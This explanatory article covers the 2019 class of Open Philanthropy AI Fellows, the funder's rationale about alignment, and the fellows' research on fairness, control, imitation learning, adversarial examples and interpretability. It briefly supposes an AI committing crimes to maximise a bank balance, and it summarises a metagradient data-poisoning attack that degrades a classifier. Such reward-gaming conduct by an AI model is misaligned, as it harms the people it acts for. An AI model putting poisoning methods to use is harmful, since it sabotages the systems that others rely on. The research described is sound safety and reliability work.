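# The 2019 class of Open Philanthropy AI Fellows: the award, the research and the later careers

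## The 2019 award: who was chosen, on what terms and why

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for PhD study in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ran it and chose five yearly classes between 2018 and 2022. The second class, of May 2019, had eight members: Aidan Gomez, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Lydia T. Liu, Max Simchowitz, Pratyusha "Ria" Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti and Smitha Milli.

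A PhD fellowship pays a doctoral student's tuition and a stipend for living expenses. In American computer science departments, students without a fellowship usually get their funding from their adviser's research grants or from teaching. Grants tend to be tied to a specific project, and teaching takes time, so a student with outside funding has somewhat more say over what to work on.

AI was one of several causes Open Philanthropy supported. It recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2018, according to *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most of that went to six areas: risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). In 2019 it recommended more than $200 million, according to *Our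 Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, and the awards to the 2019 fellows made up roughly one percent of that.

The grant was about $2,325,000 over five years. The public record of the award, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), lists Daniel Dewey as grant investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into the grant. More than 175 people applied, so the acceptance rate was about 4.5 percent or slightly lower. Open Philanthropy said it looked for strong academic records, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and for students who wanted their research to focus on how AI will affect the world at large over the long run. Only the last criterion relates to the funder's particular concern, and it did not require past work on the subject.

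### Machine learning and the case for the fellowship

The fellows mostly study models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a person wrote. A model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, for example, contains a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, a developer collects records of past borrowers and runs a procedure that compares the model's predictions with what those borrowers did. A loss function turns the size of the mistakes into a single number. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that number, and repeats these steps, often millions of times. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress in AI, the parameters are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the previous one.

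In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than by copying correct answers. Training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely.

Both methods produce a system that scores well on a measure somebody chose, in situations like those it trained on, and much of Open Philanthropy's technical concern follows from that. In a later version of the programme's page, which mentions the company Anthropic and so dates from 2021 or after, Open Philanthropy sorted the research it found promising into three groups. The first, reward learning, aims to have systems learn from people the goals that are too complex to write down. The page gives the example of a system built to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do so. The second, reliability or robustness, deals with the fact that a model can score well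 in training and do arbitrarily badly on inputs unlike its training data, including those an adversary has designed to make it fail. The third, interpretability, studies why a model gives the outputs it gives, which would help a human supervisor judge whether to trust it.

All three serve alignment, the field's term for making an AI system pursue what people want from it. Open Philanthropy argued that AI systems will eventually far outdo both individuals and groups of people at a wide variety of tasks, with a reasonable chance of this happening within a few decades. Systems acting for their designers would then probably exert most of humanity's influence over the world, so it would matter a great deal whether they robustly tried to do what their designers intended. To decide which research might help, the funder assumed that developers would build such systems with the general methods already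 in common use, and asked how those methods could go wrong. If that assumption holds, a good deal of ordinary machine learning research bears on alignment, even when the people doing it don't consider themselves safety researchers, but much less of it does if powerful AI comes from some quite different method.

The 2019 announcement was shorter and more general. Open Philanthropy wrote that progress in AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. It thought the most likely result was a large improvement in human well-being, but it also saw significant risks. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and act on their conclusions. The funder also planned gatherings once or twice a year, where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet researchers with similar interests.

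### What the fellows received

Open Philanthropy published a total for the 2019 class but no yearly breakdown, so the yearly terms have to be inferred from notices for later rounds. The closest round had a deadline in October 2019 and produced the 2020 class. GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing by the Rutgers University office that helps graduate students find funding, gives that round's terms as a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year in research support, and tuition and fees, through the fifth year of the PhD. A year later, UCSB GradPost, a site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, listed the same amounts. It added that support began in the year of selection and that full-time PhD students in any country could apply with any topic in AI. The amounts were unchanged in the call for the 2022 class, which Bergal (2021) posted as *Open Phil AI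 Fellowship* to a mailing list for women in machine learning. That call offered up to five years of support with possible renewal, and said the research money was for travel, equipment and similar expenses. Because the amounts were the same in three consecutive rounds, the 2019 class probably received them too.

Divided evenly, $2,325,000 comes to about $290,600 per fellow, but individual awards may have differed because support stopped at the end of the fifth year of the PhD and so was worth more to students just starting. On the later terms, Karamcheti, who was about to start a PhD, would have had five years of support, or $250,000 in stipend and research money. Ilyas, at the end of a first year, would have had four years and $200,000. Kalluri and Milli, both second-year students, would each have had three years and $150,000. Tuition and fees were extra. Open Philanthropy called its total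 an estimate partly because these vary by university and partly because of exchange rates, which applied to Gomez, the only fellow studying outside the United States.

### The eight fellows in May 2019

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow. Three were at the University of California, Berkeley. Liu, advised by Moritz Hardt and Michael I. Jordan, worked on the theory of learning algorithms, seeking guarantees of reliable performance and ways to understand how an algorithm affects different people when the setting changes in response. Simchowitz, a student of Benjamin Recht and Jordan who had shared a best paper award with Liu at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, studied problems that unfold over time, where the learner decides what data to collect next or the environment reacts to its actions. Milli, advised by Hardt and Anca Dragan, wanted to make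 systems "more value-aligned" and concentrated on the difficulties that arise because people's partly irrational choices are an imperfect guide to their preferences and because people change their behaviour to suit the rule used to judge them.

Two of the fellows, Ilyas and Adebayo, were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and their biographies name no adviser. Ilyas was interested in building robust and reliable systems, and in the principles that explain why modern methods work. Adebayo wanted provable methods for reliable behaviour under constraints of privacy and security, robustness when real-world data drift away from the training data, and fairness. Researchers usually express fairness as a fairness criterion, a mathematical condition on how a decision rule treats different groups.

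Kalluri, at Stanford with Stefano Ermon and Dan Jurafsky, worked on finding and inducing conceptual reasoning inside models, believing this could help shape "a more radical and equitable AI future". Karamcheti was due to start at Stanford after a one-year residency at Facebook AI Research in New York, and hoped to build agents that connect language to the world around them, collaborate with people and act safely. Gomez, who later co-founded the company Cohere, was studying at Oxford under Yarin Gal and Yee Whye Teh. He was looking for ways to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters and hundreds of tasks, and took what the biography calls a humanist stance on the risks of machine learning.

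Most of these interests fit into the funder's three groups. Milli's work on learning preferences is close to reward learning, Ilyas and Adebayo were working on reliability, and Kalluri was working on interpretability. Gomez's technical work is harder to place, because bigger networks are generally more capable and Open Philanthropy's argument for worrying about AI starts from growing capability. The criteria did not exclude such work, and the mandate was broad enough to more or less encourage it.

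### Broad talent or committed safety researchers

One objection to choosing fellows this way is that a programme meant to reduce risks from advanced AI could instead have funded students who already worked on those risks. Strong machine learning students at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Oxford seldom lack funding. Liu already held a Microsoft Ada Lovelace Fellowship, and Bergal's call for the 2022 class explicitly welcomed applicants who had other funding. So the award probably had little effect on whether these eight people did a PhD. It may have affected their choice of topic, but that is uncertain too, because a student with independent funding still needs an adviser who cares about the topic. On a less charitable view, the programme mainly raised the prestige of a young field by associating it with people who were going to succeed anyway.

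Open Philanthropy said its basic aim was to let excellent researchers think through for themselves, alone and as a community, which work is most valuable. It expected them to develop many promising directions that were missing from its own list. The published terms did not require fellows to work on alignment, so the approach relied on their judgement and could succeed only if their interest in AI's long-run effects lasted through a PhD. The gatherings were presumably meant to help sustain that interest.

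Open Philanthropy also funded committed safety researchers, though on a smaller scale. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". That year's fellowship class cost almost eight times as much. The comparison overstates the imbalance, since Open Philanthropy also listed continued support in 2019 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on alignment, and for the non-profit Ought. A critic could therefore object to the proportions, but could hardly claim that the funder had overlooked committed safety researchers.

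Which side was right depends on what the fellows went on to do, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the programme. Its review of 2019 lists welcoming the second class among the year's highlights but gives no further detail.

### The other classes and the end of the programme

The 2019 class was the most expensive of the five, in total and per fellow. The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages: *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), the 2019 and 2020 pages, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022). Each average is the class total divided by the number of fellows.

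| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | $177,900 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | $290,600 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | $1,840,000 | $167,300 |

These figures are uncertain, because Open Philanthropy's records do not always agree with those of Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for much of what Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) gives $1,135,000 for the first class, presumably an earlier estimate. Open Philanthropy's page for 2021 refers to four fellows but introduces five, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists five fellows and $1,300,000, which would raise that year's average to $260,000. The 2019 class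 still has the highest average. Part of the gap with 2018 may be because three of that year's seven fellows were at Oxford or ETH Zurich, where tuition tends to be lower than at American private universities. The 2022 average is low partly because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows.

The kind of student chosen also changed. In the 2022 biographies, seven of eleven fellows used some form of the word "align" about their own research, compared with only Milli in 2019. The stated criteria were the same, but by 2022 the programme was choosing many more people of the kind described in the objection above. Alignment had become a more common research topic in the meantime, so the shift may reflect the pool of applicants as much as any decision by the funder.

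The 2022 class was the last. The list of fellowship grants that Open Philanthropy still had online in November 2025 stops there, and the organisation seems never to have announced or explained the programme's end. Its attention to the programme may have been waning by 2022. Dewey was an investigator for each of the first four classes, together with Catherine Olsson in 2020, but the 2022 page lists no investigator and, unlike the earlier pages, doesn't mention planned gatherings. A change of staff could explain both differences, but that is a guess.

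The Future of Life Institute has run a similar programme since 2021, with fellowships that include one for PhD students who plan to work on AI existential safety, meaning the prevention of AI catastrophes that would threaten humanity as a whole. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026, and described this as a pause to reassess the programme's direction. Open Philanthropy's last awards were to run for five years from 2022, and one fellow in that class, Cassidy Laidlaw, deferred until 2023, so some of the money may still be reaching students in December 2026.

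## Proofs about lending, learning and control: Liu and Simchowitz

Liu and Simchowitz were already co-authors when Open Philanthropy chose them. Their 2018 award was for *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a paper about lending that they wrote with Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf and Liu's adviser Moritz Hardt. Researchers had proposed fairness criteria for lending decisions, mostly on the intuition that they protect a disadvantaged group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how such criteria affect the group afterwards, and proved that a criterion meant to help a group can leave it worse off than if the lender had simply maximised profit.

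### When a fairness criterion lowers credit scores

Their model has a bank and two groups of people. Everyone has a credit score, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying a loan. Scores in group A, the disadvantaged group, are generally lower. The bank sets a cut-off for each group and lends to the people above it. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and people without a loan keep the same score on average.

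The paper measures lending's effect on a group by the change in the group's mean score after one round, Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x). Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the fraction of people with that score who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. A positive total is improvement, zero is stagnation, and a negative total is decline, which the paper also calls active harm.

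Liu and colleagues compared a bank that only maximises profit with a bank that must also meet one of two fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same fraction of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same fraction of the people in each group who would repay.

In their simulation a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of 75p − 150(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 2/3. In one version the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Its expected profit, in units of what it earns on a repaid loan, is then p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 4/5. A profit-maximising bank therefore never lends to people who can expect to lose points. It also turns away people with p between 2/3 and 4/5, who would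 benefit on average, so some pressure to lend more to group A is good for the group.

Too much pressure is harmful, as a made-up population of 1,000 people shows:

| Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B | Expected score change per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 540 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 0 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 70 | 360 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

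Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 10 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, and group A's mean score rises by 5.25 points. If it also lent to the 20 people in the middle row, the rise would be 6.75. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Group B is nine times larger, so the bank does better by raising group A's share to 60 percent than by turning away good customers in group B. It then makes 30 loans to people in group A who have only an even chance of repaying, and the group's mean ends up 4.5 points below where it started. Each of those 30 loans lowers the mean, but the safer borrowers' gains offset the losses until group A's 48th loan, after which the group is worse off than before any lending.

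Equal opportunity would be even worse in this population, with a fall of about 7.7 points. In other populations it is the less harmful of the two criteria, and Liu and colleagues found that neither gives better results in general. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend less to group A than it would without any criterion.

For the simulation they used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and compared Black with white non-Hispanic borrowers. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its gain on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's expected mean score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as profit maximisation and did no harm. When the loss was ten times the gain, none of the rules did harm. Such a bank breaks even only at a repayment probability of 10/11, so it is much more reluctant to lend to anybody.

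The result depends heavily on payoffs that Liu and colleagues assumed, and no bank tried the rules on real customers. The model also covers only one round of lending, and they warned that economic conditions might matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. In the criteria's favour, they found that if the bank underestimates group A's scores, it lends that group too little to begin with, so a fairness criterion is less likely to push lending too far. They also cite a 2018 model of the labour market by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in which demographic parity in temporary jobs leads to an equitable result in permanent ones. The paper is best read as a proof that good intentions don't guarantee a good result, and it is weak evidence about how often demographic parity does harm in practice.

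Liu, Simchowitz and their co-authors suggested instead maximising the disadvantaged group's improvement directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. This needs a reliable model of how loans change people's scores, which may be the hardest part. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) later developed a learning algorithm to address the same concern. They proved that the probability of it returning a rule with unfair long-term effects stays below a limit the user sets.

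### People who respond to the rule

Borrowers in the 2018 model don't react to the bank's policy. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019, published at a conference in 2020), Liu, Wilson and colleagues let people decide whether to become qualified. Becoming qualified has a cost, such as the time and money for a degree, and acceptance brings a reward. A person invests if the cost is less than the reward multiplied by how much being qualified raises the chance of acceptance for members of their group. The institution then updates its rule to suit the new population, people respond again, and so on.

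Suppose the reward is 0.8 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a rule that makes no mistakes, 80 percent of a group invests. Now suppose each of two groups has its own perfect rule, but the first group's rule misjudges a quarter of the second group. Under that rule, being qualified raises a second-group member's chance of acceptance from 25 to 75 percent, so only 40 percent of the second group invests. If the institution gains more from a qualified person than it loses on an unqualified one, it will keep the rule that fits the group with more qualified people. Under a compromise rule, 60 percent of each group would invest, but any small imbalance tips the system towards one group or the other. This can happen even if neither group has an inherent disadvantage.

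Liu and colleagues studied two remedies: separate rules for each group and subsidies for the cost of investment. Separate rules solve the problem when a perfect rule exists for each group. Otherwise, they can keep a group that starts with few qualified people at a low rate of qualification. Subsidies are more dependable because they always create an equilibrium with more qualified people, though the system may not settle there. In simulations with the 2003 credit data, a very large subsidy for the Black group produced a cycle and a lower average rate of qualification, and large subsidies for one group sometimes reduced investment by others.

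The model assumes the institution knows its own error rates exactly, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. It also assumes that people who invest in becoming qualified will succeed. As the authors point out, a capable business owner can still default after an economic shock.

### Whether a prediction helps anyone act

Liu next asked whether even a perfect prediction helps much in improving the outcome. Universities, for example, try to predict which students will drop out. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) distinguished how useful a measurement is for predicting an outcome from how useful it is for choosing what to do.

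At a hypothetical college, one student in four is overworked at a job and one in four, independently, lacks the calculus the course requires. Either problem makes a student drop out, and the college can fix only one problem per student. About 44 percent of students will drop out, but even with a perfect prediction of who they are, the college won't know which problem each one has. If it tutors all of them, it saves only about 43 percent of them, because the others are overworked. If tutoring costs half as much as keeping a student is worth, this loses money, so the perfect prediction has no value for action. A calculus test predicts dropping out less well, but tutoring the students who fail it saves three in four of them and is worth the cost.

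Liu and her coauthors proved that when every factor is either good or bad, a prediction of the outcome is the best single measurement only if one action would fix every bad case, which is rare. But the proof compares prediction with any measurement the college could choose, including some that nobody knows how to make. An existing risk score may still be better than nothing when help is cheap. The proof also assumes that the college knows what its interventions do, which is often the main uncertainty in education.

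The question came partly from earlier work with education researchers, which Liu published in 2023 with Serena Wang, Tolani Britton and Rediet Abebe. One of the researchers they consulted said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." Liu has kept working on the topic. She was the first of 35 authors on *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), and in late 2026 a Princeton University research list included a paper by Liu and Kara Schechtman on human expertise in algorithm-assisted college advising.

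Liu finished her PhD in 2022 and worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, according to her Princeton University staff profile, *Lydia Liu*. She has been an assistant professor of computer science at Princeton since January 2024. She told Schwarz (2024), in the interview *Lydia Liu, an expert on the social impacts of machine learning*, that when students do better, the algorithm is never the only reason, because people have to put a lot of work into deciding how to use its output.

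### Learning to control an unknown system

Simchowitz also studies decisions that change what happens next, but mostly in machines. In a standard control problem, a list of numbers x describes the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone, and a controller chooses an input u at each step. The next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where w is random noise and the matrices A and B describe how the system responds. Each step has a cost, which grows with the square of the state and the input, so the controller tries to keep the system near zero without using much force. Engineers have long known how to compute the best controller when A and B are known. A learner that doesn't know them has to find them out while it is already controlling the system.

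Regret measures the effect of that ignorance as the learner's total cost over T steps, minus the total cost the best linear controller would incur on average over the same steps. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the lowest achievable regret grows as √(dᵤ²dₓT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where dᵤ and dₓ are the number of inputs and state variables. (LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, the name of this problem.) If the learner runs for 100 times as long, its total regret is about 10 times larger, so its average regret per step falls to about a tenth.

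Other researchers had conjectured that regret could grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of T, as it does in many simpler problems with similar cost functions. It can't here, because a learner that follows the best controller for its current estimate will see exactly the same behaviour from a family of slightly different systems, each of which needs a different controller. The learner has to act suboptimally to tell them apart.

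A rough calculation gives the rate. Over T steps, random noise of variance v in the inputs adds a cost of about vT. The noise also lets the learner estimate the system with a squared error of about 1/(vT), which adds a cost of about 1/v over the same T steps. The total is smallest when v is 1/√T, which makes each cost about √T.

A very simple method achieves this. The learner estimates A and B, acts as if the estimate were correct, adds some random noise, and periodically updates the estimate. Such naive exploration can be disastrously slow in general reinforcement learning, so its success here reflects a particular property of linear systems. The proof assumes that some controller can keep the system stable, and it doesn't cover strongly nonlinear systems, including most robots that handle objects.

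### Why copying errors grow

Robots like these often learn by imitation instead. A person demonstrates a task, and the developer trains a model to choose the same action in the same state. OpenVLA, a robot model that Karamcheti worked on, was trained this way. Small mistakes take the robot into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Earlier theory suggested that these errors were manageable, because for discrete actions, such as choosing the next word or chess move, the total error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task.

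*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities such as forces or angles. An error that grows by 10 percent a step, for instance, is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own.

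Their argument uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its system stable but would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. Any simple policy that copies the demonstrations well will therefore amplify its errors in at least one system. More sophisticated training on the same demonstrations doesn't help, because the limit comes from the kind of policy the learner produces.

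It is a precise case of the reliability problem that Open Philanthropy described. It is also a worst case, and the authors identified several ways out:

- The policy can commit to a short sequence of actions and carry it out without checking the state in between, which roboticists call action chunking.
- It can use randomness that varies with the state, as diffusion policies do. These start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps.
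- The expert's demonstrations can be varied enough to cover the states around the intended path.

If the system is unstable, the first two no longer guarantee anything, and any method of learning from demonstrations can fail unless the data are varied enough. In a simulation of a stable but difficult system, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Purely random inputs produced larger errors at first, but these errors didn't accumulate, and the random inputs eventually did better than all the learned policies.

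Three later papers bear on these explanations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports the first and third with further theory. Roboticists had usually justified chunking as a way to plan ahead or cope with delays, but the paper attributes part of its benefit to stability. It also finds that adding a fixed amount of noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations is enough to teach the robot to recover from mistakes. Earlier methods had the expert return repeatedly to correct the robot, which is much more work.

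The evidence on diffusion policies is more mixed. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), with Simchowitz among the senior authors, tested why these and similar generative policies work well, using 28 common benchmarks. The least important factor was their ability to represent several ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, which many researchers had thought explained their success. Most of the benefit came from adding noise and computing each action in stages, with training at every stage, and a simple two-step policy did as well as the full generative ones. This agrees with the 2025 proof that such policies can help even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. It doesn't confirm that state-dependent randomness is the reason, and success rates on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence of how errors grow with the length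 of a task. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, keeping several options open only where the robot faces a real choice.

Simchowitz's research and career both moved towards robotics. Simchowitz's CV lists a Berkeley PhD in 2021, three years as a postdoctoral researcher in Russ Tedrake's Robot Locomotion Group at MIT, and an autumn at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. It also lists an outstanding paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, for work on whether simulators that supply exact gradients make it easier to train robots. Since January 2025 Simchowitz has been an assistant professor in the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

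## Experiments on trained models: Ilyas, Adebayo and Karamcheti

Proofs like Liu's and Simchowitz's need a system simple enough to describe in a few equations. Large neural networks are rarely that simple, so Ilyas, Adebayo and Karamcheti have relied mainly on experiments, changing the data, the model or the task to see what the trained model does. The results apply to real models but may not carry over from one model to another. Several of the best-known results come from small image classifiers that are very old by the field's standards.

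### Why tiny changes fool image classifiers

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that people can't see but that do help to classify images. Before 2019, many researchers had blamed the errors on the enormous number of possible images or on chance patterns in limited training data. On that view, the errors were a kind of defect that would eventually disappear as models improved.

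They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful when

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

which means that it points to the right class on average. It is γ-robustly useful when it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

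E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

If the shape of the ears averages 0.9 on the first measure and an adversary can shift it by at most 0.1, the shape is robustly useful, because its average is still at least 0.8. A faint texture that averages 0.3 is also useful, but if the adversary can shift it by 0.5, its worst-case average is −0.2, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use both features.

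The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. An image labelled as a deer might still look like a cat to a person. The researchers trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

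| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most striking result. If a model trained on cats labeled "deer" relied on visible shapes, it would call normal cats deer and, with every class mislabeled this way, get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7 percent, it must have learned patterns that people can't see and that also occur in normal images. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since both have probably learned similar patterns.

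The online journal Distill published several responses that August. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels, because the alterations can add faint traces of these features. Ilyas and his colleagues had designed the version in the bottom row partly to rule this out.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) made the main objection. Nakkiran created adversarial examples that fool one model while a group of ten similar models still classifies them correctly. These examples fooled newly trained models less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 83 percent for examples made in the standard way. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, accuracy on normal images was under 3 percent, compared with 24 to 33 percent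 for standard examples. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful about the class and are errors of one model.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples are features. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, since useful but fragile patterns would remain. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of why other adversarial examples transfer between models. The reply seems right, though the original paper's title suggests the stronger claim. Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

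### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Ilyas next studied how individual training examples affect a model. A datamodel, introduced by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, predicts how a model will respond to one particular input from a list of the examples in its training set. It ignores what the examples contain. For a training set S′, the prediction is

g(S′) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S′,

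where θᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. The output they predicted was the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin is a mistake.

To estimate the weights, they trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded each network's margin on every image. A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 such networks a day, so training them all would take one machine about a week. The predictions, made by simple addition, had a surprisingly high correlation, above 0.99, with the average results of training on new random subsets.

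If an image has a margin of 3, and the 150 most helpful training images have an average weight of 0.025, removing them should lower the margin by 3.75, to −0.75, and make the model misclassify the image. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4 percent of the total, was enough to cause a mistake. Mislabeling 35 was also enough.

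Training hundreds of thousands of copies of a large language model is not feasible. In 2025 Ilyas and Logan Engstrom took a different approach, based on metagradients. An ordinary gradient measures how a small change in a parameter would affect the model's error. A metagradient measures how a small change in a decision made before training, such as how much weight to give an example, would affect the finished model. Calculating one requires working backwards through the whole training run, but storing every intermediate state takes too much memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save a few states and repeat parts of training to recover the others. For a run of 1,024 steps split into 32 segments, this means storing roughly 64 states and doing about three times the computation of the original run.

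On one public benchmark for selecting image-and-text training data, the method achieved twice the improvement of the previous leader. It also makes it easier to sabotage a model. Engstrom and colleagues tampered with the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier and cut its accuracy from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91 percent.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used metagradients to predict how a specific model would change if a random 1 percent of its training examples were removed. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. This is close to a solution for small random deletions, at least when the developer can repeat the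 training run exactly and has made it smooth enough for metagradients to be informative. Many standard training runs are not smooth enough. The calculation also covers only one output at a time, so tracing everything a large model writes would still take a great deal of computation.

Ilyas did this work at MIT and had moved to Stanford's statistics department by the time it appeared. Ilyas then took a post at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simchowitz also works.

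### Saliency maps that ignore the model

The 2019 paper on adversarial examples was also discouraging for interpretability, because if a model relies on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the model does. Adebayo had already found a more basic problem with a popular type of explanation, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

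People had often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

- In the model test, the researcher replaces the trained parameters with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards. This destroys what the model has learned, so the map should change.
- In the data test, the researcher trains a second model on randomly shuffled labels. It can memorise them but can only guess on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a model with the right labels.

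Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the model test their maps barely changed however much of the model was random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. After several blocks of layers had become random, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but whether each pixel counted for or against the answer had changed completely, which a viewer could easily miss.

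Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in an image without using the model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird" because people already know where the bird is.

Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. The tests were still in use in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* used the model test to check a new kind of image classifier. A 2023 review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, stressed that only two of the original methods had passed fully.

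### From failed explanations to Steerling-8B

Adebayo later co-founded the company Guide Labs and became its chief executive. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay first published in December 2024 and revised in March 2026, repeated a version of the model test on fifteen methods, which gave plausible pictures even when the last layer was random. Adebayo concluded that explaining a finished model is the wrong approach, because ordinary training does not reward a model for organising its knowledge in a way people can read, and that developers should build interpretability in from the start. This conclusion goes well beyond the 2018 results, in which two methods passed, but the essay also cites newer evidence that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models, do no better on several measures than random versions of themselves.

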